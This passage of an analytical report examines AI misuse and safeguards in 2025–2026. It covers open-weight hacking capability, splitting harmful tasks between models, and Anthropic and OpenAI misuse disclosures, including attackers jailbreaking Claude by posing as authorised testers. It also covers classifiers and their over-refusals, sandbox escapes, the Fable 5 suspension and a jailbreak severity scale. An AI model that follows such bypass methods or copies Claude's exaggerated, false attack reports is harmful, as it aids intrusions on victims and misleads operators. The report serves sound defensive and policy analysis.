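In the newest test, from 8 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on simulated company networks as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anyone can download Kimi, while Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5. On the smallest network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two, but that is too few runs to tell which is better. Kimi refused nothing, and AISI neither jailbroke nor modified it (Martin, *Chinese open-weight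 AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, 2026).

AISI put the cost of each successful attack at about $42. This is close to the model's cost per result, but the networks had no active defenders, so attacks were less likely to be stopped than they would be in a guarded company. If defenders had stopped nine attacks in ten, each success would have cost about $420.

The gap in months is an average, and the gap varies widely between tasks. Neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest network, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both done so. The Decoder reports that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at turning browser flaws into working attacks. If only the newest closed models can do a task, a downloaded model has almost no chance of completing it, and having no safeguards to bypass doesn't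 make up for that. A criminal would have to get past a provider's safeguards or wait for a downloadable model that can do the task.

The wait gives defenders time to use the better models first. Security researchers quoted in WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* think companies that use closed models to find and fix their flaws may keep an advantage over attackers using open ones. That holds only if the fixes reach users in time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

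The objection therefore holds for easy, repetitive misuse. Tools multiply it whether or not a company hosts the model, and a hosted chatbot with good safeguards mostly sends criminals elsewhere. For the hardest intrusions, safeguards on hosted models still delay misuse by several months, though criminals can probably download a model with the same capability afterwards. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

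### Splitting the work between models

A criminal can combine a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak one that complies. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this approach in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. Many harmful tasks have a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. The strong model does the difficult part without being jailbroken, because it receives only an acceptable request, and the weak model does the harmful part.

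In one experiment, the goal was to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote a sound program, and an open-weight model then added the flaw. Across 300 cases, GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw.

| Open-weight model | Success alone, in one request | Success with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
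| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone. Jones and colleagues emphasise the Llama result, but for the models that could already do some of the work, the gain ranged from about a quarter to a doubling.

They also automated the splitting for hacking scripts. The open-weight model proposed related harmless tasks, Claude solved them, and the open-weight model learned from the solutions. Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% to 21.5%. Automation matters for scaling because dividing every task by hand would use up the time that the tools saved. Jones and colleagues had no security experts check the programs, and the test tasks came from Claude, so the sizes of these gains are uncertain. The models are also long out of date. Jones and colleagues expect the danger from combining models to grow as both kinds improve. For any given task, it could also shrink, since an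 open-weight model that can do the whole job doesn't need to be combined with another.

In the scaling model, splitting a task raises the chance of passing the safeguards to nearly 1 and takes away most of the provider's chance to stop the attempt, however well the hosted model is trained. An attacker can split tool use in the same way, by having a hosted chatbot search the web and a downloaded model write the message.

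Splitting a task has limits because the weaker model still has to do the harmful part. Adding a flaw to a finished program is easy. Moving through a company's network without permission is hard, and almost every step is harmful, so an attacker can probably get much less of that work done by sending innocent-looking requests to the stronger model.

### What the model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, go further and argue that even a single model usually cannot distinguish misuse from ordinary use. The text of a phishing email is an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harm comes from the linked page, which the model has no access to. A model could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Most questions that someone making a biological weapon would ask are also general biology questions. Even text requested for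 disinformation needn't contain anything false, since a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading part later. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user does with them.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences belong mainly where the harm arrives, for example in email scanners. These work equally well whether an email comes from a hosted model, a downloaded model or a person. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replied that some safety measures make sense inside the model, and that it is unhelpful to rule them all out. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not call refusal training useless.

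They also consider it far easier for the hosting company to judge an account's whole history after the fact than to build that judgement into the model, a concession that matters more for connected models. They add that companies had published too little to show how well such reviews worked.

Their argument fits a chat-only model best. An agent that collects the addresses, builds the page behind the link and sends 500 emails has most of the missing context in its own record. The agent may still not use that context, since GUI-Owl carried out instructions that it could recognise as harmful. A separate monitor reading the same record could do better. The user can try to keep the context from that monitor by having the agent only send the emails, but must then prepare the page and the list by hand or with another model, so the agent saves less time.

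## Comparing the estimate with recorded misuse

Real incidents are the best check on the claim that tools let one person do more harm, because they involve providers and victims who were trying to stop the attacker. In early 2024 there was little evidence of this kind. *Hacking with AI*, a report by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council think tank, divided a cyberattack into phases and found no evidence yet that language models could complete several of them without a person's help.

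The researchers expected models to help most with writing deceptive messages and gathering public information about targets. In June 2023 they had also asked four people, three of whom had no coding experience, to play hacking games with help from either ChatGPT or a search engine. The novices got working commands faster with ChatGPT, but they were bad at spotting its mistakes. Its safeguards made it less useful for general guidance, though even these users found ways round them. A test of four people can't establish much, but the conclusion fitted the models of the time and held for about 18 months.

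### Two disclosures from 2025

Anthropic then published two cases in which attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, to carry out much of an intrusion. The first appeared in *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) and the second in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025).

| | Data extortion (August) | Espionage (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A criminal | A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state |
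| Targets | Possibly 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies | About 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, with a handful of confirmed break-ins |
| Claude's share of the work | No figure | 80 to 90% of the tactical work |
| What people did | Wrote standing instructions and directed the operation | Chose the targets, then approved the attack, the use of stolen passwords and the data to take |
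| Claude's errors | No account | Exaggerated its findings, reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery |
| How Anthropic noticed | No account | The sustained activity set off its detection systems |

In both cases the attackers got past Claude's refusal training by posing as professionals doing authorised security tests, and the espionage group also split the work into tasks that each looked legitimate.

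The extortionist threatened to publish stolen data rather than encrypting the victims' files. Claude based each demand on the victim's finances and wrote ransom notes asking for between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid, so the case shows how many organisations one person could attack but gives little evidence of the profit.

It is also unclear how much the criminal did personally. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, Anthropic said humans had been "very much still in the loop" in that earlier case, in contrast to the espionage. Without a breakdown of who did what, the second description is safer to use.

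The espionage report gives working times for two stages. Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a person worked for 2 to 10 minutes. Claude then worked for 2 to 6 hours to extract data from a database, while a person worked for 5 to 20 minutes. The two stages together took a person 7 to 30 minutes per victim, so one person could supervise 16 to 68 victims in an eight-hour day. The real number would be lower, because somebody also had to build the system, choose the targets and check Claude's reports, some of which were false.

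This roughly matches the scaling model's prediction of many more attempts per person and a high failure rate. If "a handful" means five, about one in six targets was breached. Anthropic's monitoring ended the campaign but didn't prevent those break-ins. After first detecting the operation, the company spent ten days working out its extent and banned accounts as it found them.

Web search seems to have mattered much less in these cases than the ability to run commands on other people's systems and read the results. The attackers supplied most of the tools. Claude Code works from the user's terminal, and the espionage group connected it mainly to ordinary open-source security software. The attackers would still have these tools even if Anthropic cut off their access to the model directing them.

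### What outsiders could check

The espionage report names no victims and lists no internet addresses or file signatures that other defenders could look for in their own records, so outside security researchers have almost nothing to test.

Anthropic also doesn't explain exactly what the 80 to 90% is a share of. It says the estimate comes from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. Counting requests would give the model a large share, since one instruction from a person can set off hundreds of them. Counting hours would give it an even larger share in the two timed examples, about 95%. Neither count would measure the importance of human decisions, such as choosing a target, which must happen before an attack can begin. The figure is good evidence that people did little of the typing, but it doesn't show that the operation could have run without them.

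Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, because its report recommends AI, including Claude, for defence. But it also disclosed that customers had used its product to attack governments and that the product kept making things up. Those disclosures make the basic story more believable, though they don't help anyone verify the percentage.

Complaints about verification continued after Anthropic's next large report, in September 2026. The National (2026) quotes a user of X who said the company was making more claims that "cannot be verified". This criticism is less fair to the later report, which includes internet addresses and other traces for several cases. One case also has some outside support, since in July Microsoft had already described the same method of stealing data from hotel guests.

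### Fraud and propaganda

Offenders who aren't hackers appear to use models in more ordinary ways. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), they typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages.

One network, very likely in Cambodia, ran a romance scam aimed at men in Indonesia. It used ChatGPT to write social media adverts that led to an automated chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The conversation then moved to Telegram, where human workers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing victims for larger and larger payments. The chatbot handled the first conversations, when many targets presumably lose interest, and the workers spent their time on those who might pay. The need for these workers limits how much the tools can increase the results.

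OpenAI thinks the network was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. Its main evidence is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which suggested they were earning thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify those earnings, and the scammers may well have exaggerated them in reports to their bosses.

In a second scam, people posed as lawyers who could recover money the victims had already lost to fraud. They used ChatGPT most often to translate messages, and sometimes asked it for a reply in the style of a lawyer. A model without web access could do these tasks just as well.

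OpenAI also describes a refusal that probably prevented nothing. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports described an organisation with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on its own machines. An organisation of that size has other ways to get text written, so the refusal did little to hinder it.

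Producing more text doesn't guarantee that more people read it. In one influence operation, some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Writing ten times as many posts for the unpopular accounts would have added few views.

These cases suggest a smaller multiplier for scams and propaganda than for intrusions. They don't contradict Anthropic's cases, because the two companies mostly described different offences.

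### Lone attackers and stolen access

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that the method of the 2025 espionage campaign had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. In most of the operations it describes, Claude carried out or coordinated the work, while people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

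One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. A Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations included two undergraduates. Russian-speaking spies had AI agents check whether security products could detect their malware, and rebuild any that was detectable. Each of these operations would once have needed more skilled labour, though Anthropic had no comparison group and could only estimate how much more.

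The attack with the most striking speed was by a criminal affiliated with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. Working from one software provider, the criminal collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, or roughly one company every 50 minutes. AI agents did nearly all the work, but the shared supplier also greatly increased the attack's reach, because a single break-in gave access to all the companies. ShinyHunters had carried out large thefts before these cases, so AI doesn't account for all of the scale.

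Another criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, using much the same method on each. One aim was to access an unreleased version of Claude, but every attempt to do so failed. With automation, each attack took less effort, but the hardest target was no easier to reach, so a count of attacks would badly overstate this criminal's success.

Several attackers also used other people's accounts. They stole API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, and ran their attacks at the customer's expense. The activist did this for a month, and an affiliate of ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If an account is banned, such an attacker only has to find another key. The activist rotated between keys so that the traffic mixed with that of their legitimate owners, which makes monitoring by account much less reliable.

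Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, and says that Mythos's safeguards greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may be part of the reason, but Anthropic also restricts who can use Mythos, and attackers could do a great deal with the older models anyway.

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists other cases from the report, tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO adds that Anthropic blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. This is evidence that people try to use chatbots for such research, but not that a chatbot has brought anyone close to a weapon.

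### The warnings of autumn 2026

Official agencies were slow to see a general increase in attacks. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This was still the case on 3 November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

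Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The change may reflect the time victims take to discover and report a break-in. The statements may also cover different things, because attackers can switch to AI without the total number of attacks rising much.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's explanation that attackers are using agent frameworks, software that lets a model run a series of security tests, with cheap open-weight models or access from illegal resellers. Organisations in several sectors have reported incidents. The agents exploit familiar weaknesses with tools that a typical attacker could already get, but they work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now.

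This is the closest official support for the claim that the ability to act multiplies misuse, since the NCSC attributes the change to speed, scale and cost rather than new knowledge. It gives much less support to the idea that jailbreaking hosted chatbots is the main route, because some of these attackers use open-weight models. A reseller's customer may still need a jailbreak if the reseller supplies the model it advertises. Anthropic found one reseller that sold "Claude" but secretly passed the requests to a different model.

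The figures from Japan show a much clearer jump, but their link to AI is much weaker. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports that businesses told the country's privacy regulator about 830 cases of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with 303 in all of September. The daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 to 52. The total of 260 million people since April is about twice Japan's population because it counts many people more than once.

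Xinhua's account of these figures doesn't mention AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the website Nippon.com, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, while News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* refers only to concerns about the "possible use" of Chinese-developed AI. Automation might explain the fivefold rise, but other causes could contribute. For example, if attackers break into one supplier, many of its customers may each file a report. The 830 cases are therefore evidence of a surge in reported breaches, but AI's share of them is unknown.

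The FBI makes a more definite claim in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*, published on 5 December (FBI, 2026). The publication uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as an executive order now directs. It says that since at least October, attackers have run AI-enabled campaigns against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement bodies. Many recent attacks used a framework called Artex.

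The FBI bases this on its investigations and reports from victims. It lists signs of an AI agent, such as fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered passwords. Speed alone is weak evidence because ordinary scripts are also fast. Adapting to failure is better evidence. Some Artex traffic also contains the tool's name, although an attacker can change it. The framework doesn't identify the model behind it, which could be open-weight or hosted.

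Skinner adds, in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), that the FBI did not name the targeted agencies or the attackers. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Together, the British and American warnings make it hard to doubt that criminals now use agents regularly, but terms like "numerous" and "a marked rise" can't be used in a calculation.

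### How far the record can answer the question

To show that jailbreaks and web access make misuse easier to scale, an incident report would need to establish that the offender used AI, that the model had tools, and that someone had to get past its safeguards. Few reports cover all three.

| Source | Evidence that AI was involved | Did the model have tools? | Did the offender need a jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|
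| Anthropic, 2025 | The company's records of use | Yes, mostly the attacker's own | Yes, a false professional identity |
| OpenAI, February 2026 (scams) | The company's records of use | Some automation, but mostly writing and translation | Not stated |
| Anthropic, September 2026 (hacking) | The company's records of use | Usually | Seldom explained |
| NCSC, November 2026 | Incidents that organisations reported | Yes | Often unnecessary with open-weight models |
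| Japan, October 2026 | Press reports and suspicion | Unknown | Unknown |
| FBI, December 2026 | Investigations and victims' reports | Yes | Not stated |

The best evidence about individual offenders comes from the companies, and each can see only its own users. Anthropic acknowledges this but says its cases likely reflect how people misuse other leading models too. That is plausible but hard to confirm, as the Chinese propaganda case shows. OpenAI learned about the offenders' other models only because one offender asked ChatGPT to edit the paperwork. If the same people had used downloaded models for everything, no company would have had a record.

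Cases that a company catches are also a biased sample. Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations, and banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. An agent that sends several requests a second is easier to notice than a person who asks one harmful question a week. Suppose a company catches 60% of 100 offenders who use agents and 6% of 1,000 who only chat. It would ban 60 of each, and the two kinds of misuse would look equally common in its records. Agent misuse could instead be underrepresented if the most skilled users of agents are the best at hiding.

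Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of the study, reports that 67.3% of the banned accounts, or about 560, used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. A chat-only model can write malware, so this figure doesn't show how many of them depended on a connected model. Anthropic concludes that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones more in how they organise the AI's work than in their technical skill.

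Publication adds further selection, because Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The cases are useful for learning what attackers can do, but nearly useless for estimating how often they succeed. For instance, the month the activist spent on stolen keys may be unusually long, because Anthropic would be less likely to publish a case about an attacker it stopped in the first hour.

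We therefore can't estimate from recorded misuse how likely the provider is to stop an attempt, which is the scaling model's most important input. A company could publish its own figure without helping criminals. It would need to report how many harmful agent sessions it found over a period, the share in which it intervened before the harm occurred, and how many it learned of only from a victim or the police. The figure would still leave out sessions that nobody discovered, so it would overstate the share that the company stopped.

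## Choosing safeguards and responding when one is broken

A provider can act against misuse before it trains a model, when a request arrives, when the model uses a tool, and when staff later review an account. Every safeguard gets in the way of some people who mean no harm. The table gives rough judgements of each safeguard's main strength and drawbacks.

| Safeguard | What it stops best | What it misses | Main cost |
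|---|---|---|---|
| Removing material from the training data | Requests for specialist facts the model never learned | Anything the model can look up or work out | Weaker help for people who defend against the same harm |
| Refusal training | Plain requests and old jailbreaks | New framings and combinations | Refusals of innocent requests that sound bad |
| Classifiers | Recognisable harmful content, even after a jailbreak | Harm that looks like ordinary work | False alarms, and extra computing |
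| Limits on tools | Harmful actions, and theft of a user's data | Text that the user can act on alone | Slower or unfinished work |
| Identity checks and vetted access | Casual misuse and banned users who return | Stolen accounts and keys | Delay, and exclusion of people without an institution |
| Monitoring across conversations | Repeated attempts and split tasks | Answers already delivered | Storage of private conversations |

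### Removing material before training

Moonshot tried the earliest of these safeguards on Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web, the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so removing the material undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

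In December, AISI found that the finished model was still about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks. One likely reason is that breaking into a computer takes much the same programming skill as maintaining one, and no company would remove that skill from a coding model. Filtering may work better in biology, where sensitive knowledge is easier to separate. The Cognitive Revolution describes Gleave as very optimistic about it, and about GRAM, a technique from AE Studio and Anthropic for confining expert knowledge to particular parts of a model.

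Downloading a model doesn't undo the filtering of its training data, although further training can put the removed material back. Web access also weakens filtering, because a model that never learned a procedure can still read about it on a web page. Filtering is therefore most useful for knowledge that is hard to find in public sources.

### Classifiers and their false alarms

In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters called Constitutional Classifiers. A written constitution sets out what the model may and may not discuss, and a language model turns those rules into training examples for the classifiers. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* describes two tests. In one, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions, and nobody got answers to more than five. In the other, Anthropic tried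 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, and the classifiers cut the share that worked from 86% to 4.4%.

The two results come from different versions. The version that people attacked refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic reported that the later version increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. The successor it described in January 2026 uses little computing to check every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. Anthropic reported that this system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, that would be 500 wrong refusals instead of 3,800.

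If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, even a classifier that blocks only 0.05% of harmless requests will block about 50 of them for each dangerous one it could catch. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cites the January results as evidence that good defences can keep successful attacks to a minimum, but it doesn't expect any classifier to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones perfectly.

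A developer also has to decide how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A blocked request goes to a less capable Claude model, so the user usually still gets an answer.

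Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Its classifiers should always block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. They should also block high-risk work that professionals do legally, such as testing whether they can break into a client's network, until Anthropic can better recognise those professionals. Anthropic expects to allow many low-risk requests, such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other models can already find, but still blocks a large fraction of them. The fourth group, which includes debugging and installing security updates, should get through apart from false alarms.

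These classifiers largely leave out the misuse that tools make easiest to scale. Anthropic excludes fraud and scams from their scope unless they involve malware or another cyber element, although separate classifiers cover some of the excluded subjects. It also counts identifying people from public sources as low-risk. By design, a fraudster who has an agent research a thousand victims is less likely to trigger these classifiers than an authorized security tester. That may be sensible for a company worried about attacks on power grids, but robustness against cyber misuse is therefore weak evidence of robustness against fraud.

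### The price in biology

The burden on legitimate users is clearest in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because narrowing the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. As a result, students revising for exams and patients trying to understand blood tests got a weaker model.

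On 7 August Anthropic replaced that classifier with one trained on more detailed rules about what is harmless. In its tests, the new classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic says it still generally catches dangerous requests but gave no figure for how many it misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the change made the system less safe.

The remaining 15% includes much of the most important work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A narrower classifier can't fully solve this, because beneficial and harmful projects can require the same steps. For example, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen that causes the disease, and those who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure,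 isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply.

A case from Anthropic's September report shows how hard the judgement can be. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that a researcher asked Claude to help draft a grant proposal for making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and more dangerous. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also produce a worse virus. Anthropic blocked the request. It later found that the researchers were using a third-party platform that bypassed its regional restrictions and automatically sent rejected prompts to another company's model or another version. The refusal may therefore have delayed them very little, whatever their purpose.

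### Limits on tools

The strictest limit on a code tool is to give it no network connection, but this works only if the sandbox is sealed. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had closed a route, found by the security company Check Point, through which data could leave ChatGPT's code environment. The model operated as if the environment had no way out, so it didn't treat the transfer as something to resist, and the user saw no warning or request for approval.

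A list of approved sites is less restrictive, because code can still download what it needs from a few named services. It fails when an approved service lets strangers post. In the tests AISI reported in August, one agent left instructions for later agents on GitHub, which most programmers would want on such a list.

Asking users to confirm consequential actions mainly protects innocent users, but it also slows malicious ones. In the invented fraud example, the connected fraudster spent two minutes on each attempt. If confirmations added a minute to each attempt, the results in an eight-hour day would fall from about 22 to about 14, and the cost of each result would rise from $33 to $39. A single approval for a batch of 500 emails would have almost no effect.

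ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is meant to stop indirect prompt injection from sending a user's private data to an attacker. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting restricts browsing to stored copies of web pages, turns off agent mode and deep research, and prevents ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for business customers in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June.

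OpenAI says hidden instructions in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, because the setting blocks only the last step, in which data leaves. OpenAI also says the setting doesn't restrict the network access of Codex, its coding agent, or automatically turn off connected apps in workspaces that a company manages. Administrators of those workspaces have to decide which apps and actions are safe enough.

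Willison (2026) infers from the existence of this mode that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. OpenAI has other defences that are on by default. But its security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends the mode to people at higher risk even though he accepts that it makes ChatGPT less useful, which fits Willison's inference.

Check Point later bypassed Lockdown Mode as well. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported on 6 November that the weakness was in the previews ChatGPT shows of web pages it has written. The preview ran in a sandbox and needed the user's approval to contact other sites, but pop-up windows could open outside the sandbox, in the worst case without a click. OpenAI fixed this on its own servers, so users didn't have to install anything. Better refusal training would not have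 helped, because the fault was in the software around the model.

Lockdown Mode doesn't stop malicious users, because they can leave it off. A provider could impose similar limits on accounts it suspects of misuse, but it would first have to identify the right accounts. For those users, the limits would remove much of what a connected model adds to a chat-only one.

### Identity checks and vetted access

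Much of the security and biology work that Fable 5 blocks is legitimate when the right person does it. Vetted access lets a provider check who is asking. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. In biology, Anthropic is working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models for life scientists. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards.

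Vetting burdens legitimate users who are hard to verify. A university laboratory can probably prove what it does more easily than an independent security researcher or a scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve. Vetting also shifts the risk to approved accounts, which become more valuable to steal, and hackers already use stolen API keys to run attacks.

Monitoring can find misuse by an account that passed the checks if the provider keeps the records. Anthropic therefore requires 30 days' retention for Fable 5, a policy it says "carries real costs for us with customers".

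### The suspension of Fable 5

The most drastic response to a jailbreak so far came in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Government and private testers had already attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. On the day of the release, Xander Davies of AISI wrote that his team had developed a jailbreak within a few hours that got malicious answers to single questions. He described "substantial progress" towards a universal one, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

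A different finding led to the suspension. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of the researchers' report.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need such checks. Nationality is a poor indicator of whether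 someone means harm, but a company that can check it could comply with a similar order without cutting off every customer.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that recalling models over findings like this would stop essentially all new releases by every leading developer. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law.

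Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Haiku 4.5, a small model, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. The jailbreak therefore gave an attacker no advantage over using those models, and suspending Fable 5 couldn't have kept these results from anyone with access to them.

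Anthropic ran the comparison with weaker models itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. The comparison also covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It doesn't show whether the same method could have reached something more dangerous, and the main evidence on that is Anthropic's assurance that the method gave access only to routine defensive work. Researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That supports the company's view of the safeguards as a whole but doesn't independently confirm the comparison.

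On 16 June Willison published a passage arguing that the prompts had worked because they were ordinary defensive requests. On that view, no safeguard could block them without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic's fix partly supports this. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This made the model less useful to programmers, although Anthropic's own evidence indicated that the bypass had given attackers nothing new.

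The government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. During the suspension, CNAS called for a standing process in which the government would collect jailbreak reports in one place, assess their severity and respond in proportion. It also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to meet model providers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were gaining.

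### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Companies and governments had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Respect | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Output matches a specialist's work or greatly speeds specialists up, with severe consequences |
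| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it private | Already public, or very easy to find |

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak has no quick fix, for example, or because it becomes worse when combined with another one.

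Ease of weaponisation covers only the effort needed once the attacker has the method. The hours spent finding it count under discoverability, though jailbreak timings often mix the two. Posting a method online raises its discoverability score to the maximum, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

Capability gain can also fall over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

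By Anthropic's account of what Amazon found, that jailbreak would also be CJS-0. This is a little convenient for Anthropic, which proposed the scale just after the government suspended its product over that jailbreak. Still, the rule relies on a comparison with other available tools that an evaluator would make anyway. It is weaker when a company grades jailbreaks of its own models, because the company chooses which weaker models to compare and how hard to try with them.

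Because the baseline moves, a given jailbreak of a hosted model gets a lower CJS severity rating as open-weight models improve, even though the public is no safer. CJS is therefore a reasonable guide to how urgently one company should respond, but it would be a misleading measure of total danger. It also covers only cybersecurity, so it can't rate a jailbreak for biological weapons.

### Getting a report to the company

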